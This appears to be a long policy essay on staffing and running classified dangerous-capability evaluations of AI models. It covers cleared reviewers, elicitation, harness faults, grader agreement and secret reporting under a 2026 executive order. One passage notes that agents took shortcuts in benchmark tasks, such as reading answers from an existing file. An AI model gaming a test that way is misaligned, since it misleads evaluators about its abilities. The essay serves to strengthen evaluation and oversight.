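Anthropic's own channel to the government came into doubt in 2026. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that on February 27 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

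It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued. The executive summary of Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions evaluations for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons. That omission is weak evidence that the testing stopped, since Anthropic had already been leaving nuclear tests to the NNSA.

If the channel closed, Anthropic could keep using the indicator list, but nobody would tell it when the list needed changing. A team that depends on one agency should therefore ask early for what it would need to continue alone, such as the date of the list, the model versions behind it and a set of approved test prompts. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. If several companies held the same list, a dispute with one of them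 wouldn't end the NNSA's work on the list.

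## Rotating cleared reviewers through the team

The NNSA could write Anthropic's list of indicators because it had weapons specialists with clearances and a year to spend on Claude. Most teams have no such specialists, so they have to borrow reviewers for a few weeks or months at a time. The hard parts are getting these reviewers cleared before the test starts and making sure each one grades the way her predecessor did.

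### What reviewers do

Reviewers write the controlled questions, or check the ones an agency supplies, and then grade the model's answers. Two people should grade each answer without seeing each other's marks, and a third should settle any disagreement. Ideally none of the three wrote the question, because an author knows what she meant and may read a vague answer too generously.

Reviewers also check each sanitized summary against the transcripts behind it before the summary goes to release review. They advise the uncleared builders on the harness and the proxy tasks, but must not reveal what the real items contain.

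Reviewers aren't interchangeable across subjects, because they need the right expertise as well as the right clearance. Grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires access to Restricted Data, and a nuclear physicist can't grade answers about virology, whatever clearances they hold. A team that tests models for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons capabilities therefore needs a separate group of reviewers for each.

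### Where to find them

The US testing centre at NIST, now called CAISI, borrows people from other agencies. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members lend specialists and equipment, and they develop tests and carry out red-teaming together.

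Under the centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, evaluators from across government may join its tests, and NIST says they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST's announcement doesn't specify how many involved classified material or staff borrowed from other agencies. The centre also recently wrote guidance on AI incidents with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

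Borrowing cleared reviewers from other agencies makes sense for a centre with little money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government can pay an outside expert or consultant up to about $163,000 a year, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025). Four experts at that rate would cost about $650,000, or 6.5 per cent of the centre's budget. A secondee costs the centre much less if her own agency keeps paying her. But that agency can call her back when it gets busy, and she may be reluctant to contradict its view of the threat.

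Staff of the national laboratories often know the weapons best. Ten of the laboratories, including Pacific Northwest, are in TRAINS (PNNL, 2024). The Institute for Law & AI expects that people from federally funded research centres, which include most of these laboratories, can be brought in somewhat faster because more of them already have clearances. If a laboratory wrote the questions, though, someone from elsewhere should do at least half the grading.

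Cleared employees of AI companies know more about getting a model's best performance. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised to have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". However, that agreement covers the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models on classified networks, and the researchers are there partly to guard against uses such as mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI also said it wouldn't give the Pentagon models without safeguards, whereas developers often give government testers such models. The agreement is evidence that OpenAI will have cleared safety researchers, but not that they will test what its models can do.

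Employees of AI companies shouldn't grade their own company's model, because they have a conflict of interest, and a rival may not want them to see its model. They would be more useful on elicitation. Selling their shares may not remove suspicion of bias. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director of the US centre after four days. He had given up his Anthropic equity, but White House officials were still concerned about his ties to the company, according to Tom's Hardware.

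A standing advisory group is more independent. The best known is JASON, made up mostly of academic scientists, many with clearances, which has advised the US government since 1960 and does much of its work in the summer. Its members have university jobs to go back to, so they can more easily disagree with an agency. But people who meet for part of the year can't grade hundreds of answers at short notice. They are better suited to checking the threat model or settling the hardest disputes. Such a group can also depend heavily on one sponsor. In 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's main contract lapse, and the NNSA had to step in to keep the group going.

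A sensible mix would have laboratory staff and secondees do the grading, company employees do the elicitation, and advisers handle disputes. This division is based on incentives and hiring rules, since there is little public evidence about which group grades most accurately.

### How many reviewers a test needs

Suppose a model gives 600 answers that software can't grade reliably. If two reviewers read each answer and each reading takes ten minutes, grading takes 200 hours. At 30 hours of grading per reviewer per week, that is 6.7 reviewer-weeks, so the team needs four reviewers to finish in two weeks.

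Two weeks is a realistic window. The June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the team also has to set up and run the test in that time.

Four reviewers can supply 240 hours in two weeks, which leaves 40 to spare, but practice and disagreements can take more than that. If each reviewer first grades 30 practice answers, that adds 20 hours altogether. If the graders disagree on 90 answers and a third person spends 20 minutes on each, that adds another 30. The total is then 250 hours, so the team needs a fifth reviewer. Even without this extra work, it would need a fifth if someone fell ill on the first day, because three people can supply only 180 of the 200 hours required.

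| Plan | Grading hours | Reviewers for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Grade all 600 answers twice | 200 | 4 |
| The same, with practice and disputes | About 250 | 5 |
| Grade every answer once and a fifth of them again | 120 | 2 |
| Let software grade, and have two people check the same 100 answers | 33 | 2 |
| Grade 600 long transcripts twice, at 30 minutes each | 600 | 10 |
| Grade all 600 answers twice, using advisers who can spare six hours a week | 200 | 17 |

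Grading only a fifth of the answers twice, rather than all of them, saves 80 hours. This works well if the reviewers grade those 120 answers first. If they mostly agree, each remaining answer needs only one grader. If they don't, the team learns early that it needs more people or a clearer marking guide.

### Why recruitment has to start a year ahead

The Institute for Law & AI found that even the government's faster hiring routes typically take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months more. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is classified information with its own access controls, takes at least six months and often a year or longer. If the clearance investigation starts only after hiring, a new reviewer who needs the higher clearance won't be ready for at least nine months.

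| Hiring route | Who can serve | Usual time to hire | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Nobody from a for-profit company; two years, with one extension of up to two more |
| Expert or consultant | People from any employer, or none | Can be fast, but internal reviews may slow it | May not do the work of the agency's regular employees |
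| Schedule A, a set of special appointments | Depends on the category | Weeks or months | The government pays the full cost; some categories cap the days served each year |

If an agency's own staff normally grade the answers, the limit on consultants may prevent it from hiring one to do that job.

Borrowing someone who already has a clearance doesn't always avoid the wait, because a second agency can take weeks or months to accept it. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that the holder can't do much.

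The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI experts. The government would clear them in advance, train them together perhaps twice a year, and call them up when it needed them. Until then they would stay in their ordinary jobs, on what the institute calls "zero-hour" status. The institute also proposes that agencies list the AI experts they already have, write emergency work into contracts, open a hiring route to company employees, and train better recruiters. It wants a faster clearance track for AI experts and more consistent rules on past drug use, because it thinks the current rules exclude or discourage many people in Silicon Valley.

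The analysis draws partly on interviews, considers only US citizens and is about emergencies, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers for planned tests wait. But the case for clearing people early is even stronger for planned tests, because everyone knows another model is coming. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000, so clearing five reviewers would cost about $25,000. Companies can't clear spare staff, so the government has to sponsor this reserve itself.

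### Vetting in the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute sets vetting by role. It can hire almost all nationalities for technical jobs, and some roles need no national security vetting, according to its *Careers* page. However, every post on its chemical and biological weapons team requires Developed Vetting, which the institute sponsors, according to its *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*. Developed Vetting involves detailed questionnaires, credit checks, interviews with referees and a long interview with a vetting officer, according to the Ministry of Defence Police.

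That notice requires five years' residence in Britain out of the last ten, including 12 months in a row, but not British citizenship. Its standard wording says that the institute may be able to hire people of any nationality. The Canadian virologist from the earlier example, who can't get a US clearance at all, could therefore apply after five years in London. But the careers page says Developed Vetting usually requires ten or more years of residence, so applicants should check the notice for each job.

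The team has also reserved for British nationals a post that might go to an uncleared builder in the US model. *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* requires Security Check clearance, a level below Developed Vetting, and may also require the higher level. With everyone cleared, the engineer can read the crash log herself, and nobody has to wait two days for release review. However, requiring clearance reduces the number of candidates and slows hiring. Dual nationals can apply, but vetting may still look into their background. For a cybersecurity post that needs Developed Vetting, the Alan Turing Institute asks applicants for both their current nationality and their nationality at birth.

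### How long a reviewer should stay

Short terms spread knowledge. If a team has four posts and changes the holders every three months, 16 people a year learn how to run these tests, compared with four if each person stays a year. Short terms also make capture less likely, where a reviewer has worked with a developer or an agency for so long that she starts to share its interests or hopes for a job there.

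Pressure may also come from above. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. ABC also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that the administration could soften findings to please the industry. A reviewer on loan is probably freer to object in writing.

But reviewers on short terms lose a larger share of their time to setup. Getting a newcomer a building pass, computer and accounts normally takes a few weeks, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If it takes three, a reviewer on a 12-week term loses a quarter of the term, while one who stays a year loses about 6 per cent.

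Grading also becomes less consistent. Suppose the first reviewer counts advice as useful if a trained chemist could follow it, and her successor counts it only if a beginner could. A new model may then score 40 per cent where the old one scored 55, even though the two are equally capable. The clearest sign of this problem is a sudden change in scores when the reviewer changes.

For a team that tests constantly, terms of about a year with staggered start dates work well. With four posts, one person leaves each quarter and three experienced reviewers remain. The replacement should arrive a month before the departing reviewer leaves, so that the two can grade the same answers and discuss any differences in their grades.

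A team that tests only a few times a year would do better to have the same reviewers return for each test. In the US, part-time "special government employees" can serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules, which is enough for 13 tests of ten working days each. The reviewers keep their outside jobs and stay current in their fields, and the team doesn't have to train new people every time. However, a contractor who goes more than 24 months without access to classified material needs a new clearance, so the team shouldn't leave reviewers idle that long.

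Either way, the team needs a calibration set, a fixed collection of perhaps 30 answers that experienced reviewers have already graded and discussed. New reviewers grade the set before they start on real answers, and everyone grades it again every few months, since long-serving reviewers' standards can drift too. The set should be mostly borderline cases, because almost anyone can recognise a perfect answer or a refusal. The team also needs to replace the set once people remember the grades.

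The reviewers should write down how they settled each dispute and why. For example, they might write, "The answer leaves out a quantity but explains how to work it out, so it gets half marks." A newcomer can read 50 of these entries in an afternoon. The record stays on the controlled side because it describes real answers. If it stops growing while the reviewers are still grading difficult material, they may have started deferring to whoever is most senior instead of marking independently.

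### Secrecy after the job ends

A reviewer who grades answers for two weeks takes on a duty of secrecy for life. Standard Form 312, the US nondisclosure agreement for classified information, binds the person who signs it while she has access and "at all times thereafter", unless the government releases her in writing. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she has to ask an official before she discloses it.

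People with access to sensitive compartmented information also agree to prepublication review, which means they must submit anything they write that may draw on that information before showing it to anyone without access. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over the profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government didn't claim in that case that the book contained classified information.

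A chemist who publishes openly about AI could find this a heavy burden to accept for two weeks' work. Before she signs, the team should tell her which agency will review her papers and how long it usually takes. She should also keep dated copies of her existing notes and drafts so she can later show which ideas she had before she saw anything secret.

Conflict-of-interest law also restricts reviewers after they return. The Institute for Law & AI explains that someone on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act generally may not advise others afterwards, including the organisation that lent her, in connection with the work she did for the government. A university that lends a virologist hoping to learn how the government tests models may therefore learn very little from her, even about unclassified matters.

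### How advice gives secrets away

A reviewer can leak controlled content without stating it. If the builders show her ten proxy tasks on ten topics and she marks only the one on filtration "too easy", they may reasonably guess that the real test has a hard question about filtration. Her requests and searches can reveal as much as her answers. If she asks the builders to support a particular file format, or repeatedly looks up the same three papers on an open network, a colleague may work out why. Yes-or-no answers add up as error codes do, and four of them can identify one topic out of 16, even if the builder only wanted to make his proxies more realistic.

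As a precaution, the reviewer can comment on every task in a batch, and only on agreed features such as the number of steps and the length of the answer. She can also limit her scientific advice to what she could support from a published source. Any other advice should go through release review. That is slow, so reviewers will be tempted to give advice informally. If the proxies suddenly become much more like the real items and no approved note explains the change, someone has probably given such advice.

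## Testing whether the split has distorted the results

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 35 per cent of a set of controlled tasks, and a split team reports a score of 34 per cent. Before the developer relies on that score, someone should check whether the model would have reached 35 per cent if the team had not been split.

Four kinds of error could have moved the score.

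| Error | How it hides a capability | How it exaggerates one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Poor prompts, tools or time limits keep the model from doing its best | Hardly ever |
| Harness fault | The software crashes or fails to recognise correct answers | The software drops unreadable answers from the total or gives them credit |
| Unrepresentative proxies | The model fails proxy tasks that need skills the real tasks don't | The proxy tasks are easier than the real ones |
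| Inconsistent grading | Some graders are too strict | Some graders are too generous |

Weak elicitation almost always lowers a score, so a split team should be more suspicious of a reassuring result than of an alarming one. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a plausible score does not prove that the test worked.

Splitting the work makes all four errors harder to notice. The builder who wrote the faulty code never sees the answers it discarded, and the operator who sees them may not know what the code was supposed to do.

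### How limited access hides capabilities

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into model access, information and time. Model access starts with black-box access, where evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model. Information covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, and the developer's own test results and safety measures.

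Limiting any of these can cause a false negative, where a dangerous capability exists but the evaluators miss it. Evaluators with black-box access can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so their result depends on which techniques they choose. Safety filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may leave too few runs for a reliable estimate. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting alone misses. An evaluator who doesn't know the model's standing instructions may mistake a refusal for inability. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat runs that failed.

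Charnock and colleagues add that limited access can also cause false positives, because evaluators in a hurry can't recheck an alarming result. They argue from earlier research and companies' public reports, not from an experiment that varied access. They support the direction of the effect well but don't estimate its size.

An uncleared builder in a split team is worse off than an outside evaluator with black-box access, who can at least read the model's answers.

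The paper's proposed safeguards would let developers give evaluators more access. Evaluators could study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts could expire automatically and be limited to what their role requires, with all their activity logged. The paper also suggests nondisclosure agreements, supervised document rooms and a company liaison to coordinate the work. Like a reading room, these measures protect a developer's secrets but don't remove the legal barriers.

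Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

By July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share one access point and quickly hit its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, said companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". These are anecdotes from people who would benefit from more access, and nobody has counted how common the problem is. A one-week testing period would hurt a split team more than most teams, because if release review takes two working days per message,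 the builders would receive only two error reports in that week.

### A parser that loses correct answers

The parser is the part of the harness that picks the final answer out of the model's text. Suppose the model in the example solves 40 per cent of the tasks, but the parser misses 15 per cent of its correct answers. The reported score is then 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34, and the model falls below the 35 per cent threshold because of its formatting.

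A loss of that size is realistic for some models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a simple parser found no answer in models' replies to exam questions. For the small Llama 3 8B, the parser failed on 16 per cent of all replies, correct or not, to one hard test and 25 per cent to another. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were about 1 and 4 per cent. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes a case in which the scoring code accepted an answer in only one exact form, and a Llama model put brackets around the letter. Accepting both forms raised the model's score on the same answers from 45 to 74 per cent.

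To catch such a fault, the team can run tasks whose answers it already knows the model will get right. If the parser loses each correct answer with a probability of 15 per cent, the chance that 30 such tasks reveal at least one failure is

1 − 0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Smaller faults take more tasks to detect. If the parser loses only 5 per cent of correct answers, 30 tasks would reveal the fault about 79 per cent of the time, and the team would need 90 tasks to reach 99 per cent.

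This works only if the tasks use the affected format. A parser that misreads chemical formulas will handle 30 multiple-choice questions perfectly. The answers should also come from the model itself, because a person typing them in would write them more neatly. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a parser that treated citations as part of the answer, after the prompt had told the model to cite its source. The parser's output led to 154 of 400 responses being counted as correct when the prompt contained no hint, and none when it contained a misleading one. Once the citation marker was removed, all 800 responses were correct, so the hint had not misled the model as the original scores suggested.

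Known-answer tasks are the easiest check to run. Thirty easy questions contain no controlled information, so the builders can write them in a day, and the log of a separate run is easy to release.

If some answers go missing, the team should repair the parser and grade the stored answers again rather than just scale the score up, because the loss rate may be too uncertain to correct for. Losing 4 answers out of 30 is consistent with a true loss rate of 5 to 30 per cent, which would put the corrected score between 36 and 49 per cent.

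Some of the test answers should be deliberately wrong or garbled, to catch faults that inflate scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that left unreadable answers out of the total. In one result, a model scored 100 per cent after answering only 0.2 per cent of all the questions correctly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a harness silently gave a middling score of 3 whenever it couldn't read a judge model's output. A broken prompt that produced only unreadable output then scored higher than the working one.

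The machine used for testing can also affect the scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared the same model and harness under different memory and processor limits, and scores on one coding test were 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones. If the classified machine has less memory or processing power than the builders' own, that could easily account for the one-point difference between 34 and 35. The team should record the limits on both machines and include some coding tasks in the open proxy run.

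### A cleared engineer's parallel run

Known-answer tasks reveal only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. To find other faults, a cleared engineer can write her own simple harness, run a sample of the controlled tasks through it and compare the results with the pipeline's, task by task. She then reads the transcripts wherever the results differ.

Something similar happened in open research with CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent with the maintainers' standard scaffold, the instructions and tools a model uses to work on a task. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with a different scaffold, Claude Code, and it scored 78 per cent. He also found grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose to 95 per cent after the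 maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped one that was impossible.

Changing the scaffold first and the grading second made it possible to measure each error separately. Weak elicitation had lowered the score by 36 points and faulty grading by another 17. A cleared engineer should also change one thing at a time.

The grading errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20 per cent when the maintainers built the test. Stronger models found correct solutions that nobody had foreseen, and the software marked them wrong. A harness that worked well on last year's model can therefore score a newer one too low.

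Other errors made agents look more capable than they were. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the agents' logs and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an existing file from which an agent could read the answer. They checked the failures for good work and the successes for shortcuts. A split team that reads only the failed transcripts will find only the errors that hide a capability.

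Computing costs for a rerun can be small. A full run of CORE-Bench with Claude Code cost between $66 and $332, depending on the model, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, though long cyberattack tasks cost far more. The larger expense is the engineer, who might need two weeks and is probably the same person the operators rely on for repairs. Her result is informative mainly if it is higher than the pipeline's, because a lower result may only mean that she is worse at elicitation than the builders.

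### A second elicitation team

A second team can check directly for weak elicitation by working with the same model and the same budget, without seeing the first team's prompts. In a split pipeline, both teams can develop their methods on the proxy tasks and send them to the operators, who run both teams' methods on the controlled tasks. A large difference between the two scores means the score depends heavily on who did the elicitation.

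The gain from a specialised scaffold is hard to predict. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with the companies' specialised ones on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found that the specialised ones did no better. Yet one of them, Claude Code, had nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. On the corrected version of that test, Nadgir and colleagues found that the better scaffold differed by model. GPT-5.4 solved 51 per cent of the tasks with the maintainers' scaffold and 95 per cent with OpenAI's Codex, but Opus 4.6 solved every task with the maintainers' scaffold and did slightly worse with Claude Code. A team therefore can't reuse last year's methods without checking them.

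It is somewhat reassuring if the second team finds nothing new, but both teams may have missed the same technique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and that how much effort is enough remains an open question.

This check requires twice as many people with a scarce skill. A team that can't staff it could instead have an independent reviewer read the elicitation records and transcripts, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends.

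The team could also let the model work for longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models increasing budgets of tokens, the small units of text in which they read and write. About 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, the team should report it as a lower limit. Larger budgets matter less for other subjects. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, every model's score on a medical test levelled off within the standard budget, because extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A model can test code by running it, but it can't test a laboratory procedure that way.

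Larger token budgets also take longer to run. Two hundred tasks at 10 million tokens each come to 2 billion tokens. One run would take almost seven days through an access point capped at 200,000 tokens a minute, and some testers get only that long.

### Comparing model rankings

A low score on proxy tasks is reassuring only if a model that fails them also can't do the dangerous task, a condition set out in *Declare and Justify* (2024). The operators can test this by looking for a model that fails a proxy but solves the controlled task the proxy stands for. If they find one and the grading is correct, the proxy can't support a claim of safety.

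They can also run several models on both sets and see whether the rankings match. With three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and with five, one time in 120. The models should be of similar strength, because almost any test will rank a 2026 model above one from 2023.

Models can rank in the same order on both sets even if one set is easier, since every model might score 30 points higher on the proxies. The operators have to compare the scores as well when a decision depends on a 35 per cent threshold. Rankings also can't reveal a threat that neither set covers. The synthetic prompts on which Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught 94.8 per cent of harmful cases share this weakness.

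*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which is about how much AI helps people do harm, suggests that results on a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks that weren't used to fit the prediction. This is a fairly low standard, since it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Applying it requires more data than five models can supply, unless the team compares results task by task.

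Putting five models on a classified network requires a lot of hardware and the consent of each developer whose weights aren't public, so this check could take weeks. But the team needs to run it only once for each set of tasks and can do so before the next model arrives.

### Do the graders agree?

Uncleared graders can't see a controlled answer key, so they may have to work from a rubric that a cleared specialist has summarised from it. To test whether the summary is good enough, the team can take 100 answers to proxy tasks, which both sides may read. A cleared grader marks them with the full key, and an uncleared grader marks them with the summary. For example, each grader might pass 30 answers, and the two might agree on 80 of the 100.

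| | Passes with the summary | Fails with the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with the full key | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Fails with the full key | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Eighty per cent sounds good, but two people who passed 30 per cent of the answers at random would agree fairly often as well. Both would pass an answer 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time and both would fail it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time, which makes 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the graders achieved:

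κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The graders therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Raw agreement can be even more misleading when most answers get the same mark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items but would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is 0.44.

In the example, the summary grader rejected a third of the answers that the specialist passed. The total score doesn't show this because he wrongly passed the same number of others. That may not matter to a release manager who needs only the total, but an engineer who wants to know which conversations were dangerous would get a list on which a third of the entries are wrong. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so the team has to look at the two counts of ten in the table. If the summary grader had rejected those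 ten answers without wrongly passing any, his total would have been 20 per cent instead of 30.

The summary may not be the cause, though. The team needs a baseline from two cleared graders who both use the full key. If their kappa is 0.85, the summary has lost an important distinction, and its writer should try to restore it. If their kappa is also about 0.52, the marking guide is vague for everyone, and giving the uncleared grader more access wouldn't help.

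Experts disagree more than one might expect. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. They disagreed systematically because they followed different clinical schools, so averaging their ratings wouldn't have produced a neutral rating.

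Shared practice examples may help raters agree. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated medical research tools without such examples and agreed on the exact rank only 37 per cent of the time. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), outside raters worked through two practice examples before judging security threats, and they matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The two tasks are too different to prove that practice improved agreement, but it takes little effort to try.

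If each grader spends ten minutes on an answer, the check takes about 50 hours of grading, a third of it by the second cleared grader. With 100 answers, a measured kappa of 0.52 could reflect a true value between about 0.34 and 0.71, so the check is precise enough to identify a bad rubric but not to choose between two decent ones.

### No direct comparison of split and unsplit teams

No research preprint seems to directly compare split and unsplit evaluation teams. Psychologists have run experiments on how groups share information, but not with teams that test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

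The cases above come from research with no clearances involved, and they show that even teams with full access can make large errors of this kind. CORE-Bench's maintainers could read every task, answer and log, and they still reported less than half of what the model could do. So a wrong score from a split team doesn't prove that the split caused the error. Nobody has measured whether a split makes such errors more common or only slower to find.

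An experiment could measure the split's effect using harmless material. The organisers would write a secret set of chemistry problems and randomly assign evaluators either to split teams, where only some members may see the problems, or to teams where everyone may see them. All teams would test the same model for the same number of days. The organisers would also need a good estimate of the model's true ability, perhaps the best score achieved by any team or by a much longer effort. They would then compare the teams on how far and in which direction their scores differ from that estimate, how many harness faults remain, how well the graders agree, and whether each team correctly judges if the model meets a threshold.

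Such an experiment would need more evaluators than most organisations could spare for a month. If scores from teams of the same kind have a standard deviation of 8 points, it would take about a dozen teams of each kind to detect a 10-point effect reliably. With four people per team, that is nearly 100 evaluators.

An agency that already runs split assessments could learn much of this for less money. Once the split team has recorded its final score, a few cleared people with full access could spend another week on the same model, fix any errors they find, and record how much the score changes and why. The extra week alone would raise some scores, so the agency should separately count the errors that an uncleared builder would have caught if she had seen the transcripts. After ten assessments, it could publish the average change without revealing any of the tasks.

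## Reporting a finding whose evidence stays secret

A developer that wants to release a model next week needs a verdict on that model and can't wait for an average over ten assessments. If the tests were classified, the developer may have to act without seeing the evidence.

The developer has to know which version the agency tested, what the agency concluded and what to change. This usually requires a separate summary for the people who build its safeguards. The developer also needs a way to object if the testers made a mistake, such as running the model with a broken tool. Other evaluators want to know whether their results agree with the agency's. If a model appears harmless in an open test but not in the classified one, they need to know enough about the method to tell whether the two tests measured different things. The public has little use for technical detail, but people can reasonably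 ask whether anyone tested the model, what the result was and why they should believe it.

### A report in layers

One report can serve all these readers if every version has the same five parts and only the amount of detail changes. Suppose an agency has a secret threshold of 45 per cent, and a model solves 66 of its 120 classified hacking tasks, or 55 per cent. With that many tasks, the model's true success rate is probably between 46 and 64 per cent.

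| Part | Public version | Added for the developer and approved evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "The May version of the model meets our threshold for advanced hacking ability." | What the developer should change |
| Method in outline | "We gave it more than 100 tasks with its safeguards off." | Kinds of task, tools, time limits and effort spent on prompts |
| Uncertainty | "The likely range of scores lies above the threshold. The simulated networks had no human defenders." | The range itself |
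| Dissent | "One of five reviewers thought the tasks were too easy to support this verdict." | Her reasons |
| Who checked the full record | "Two people from another organisation read 50 transcripts and graded them again." | Who they were and what they couldn't see |

The public version leaves out the score so that readers can't use it to infer the threshold. If the agency announced that a model scoring 55 per cent had met the threshold and a later one scoring 43 per cent hadn't, anyone could work out that the threshold lies between the two, and each new model could narrow the gap. A developer that submits several versions could do the same with its private results, so an agency that worries about this may have to report those results to the developer as a rougher range.

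A report can easily publish the number of reviewers who disagreed without revealing anything about the tasks. The statement about checking should give the number of transcripts the checkers read, because a final result can hide mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, says in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an agent's flight booking may look correct even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way.

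The agency should also publish the same five parts for every model it tests. If it published only reassuring verdicts, readers would soon assume that any unpublished verdict was bad.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a process for reaching classified verdicts of this kind. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models: the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency). The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, has only a consulting role. The process doesn't cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

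A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order says that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. IAPS, a think tank, reads it as the power to decide which models are covered.

The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define "appropriate" or mention the public. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that receives only a "yes" can't use the order to demand reasons.

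Taking part is voluntary. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it and the government choose together. A developer that also gives those partners a month of early access might therefore have to hand over the model two months before the public gets it. News reports often leave out the partners and say 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't authorize a compulsory licence for new models.

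A designation therefore means that a model is good at hacking, not that releasing it would be unsafe. A public report should state this, because many readers would assume otherwise. The absence of a designation is even less informative. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

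### What the government has published since June

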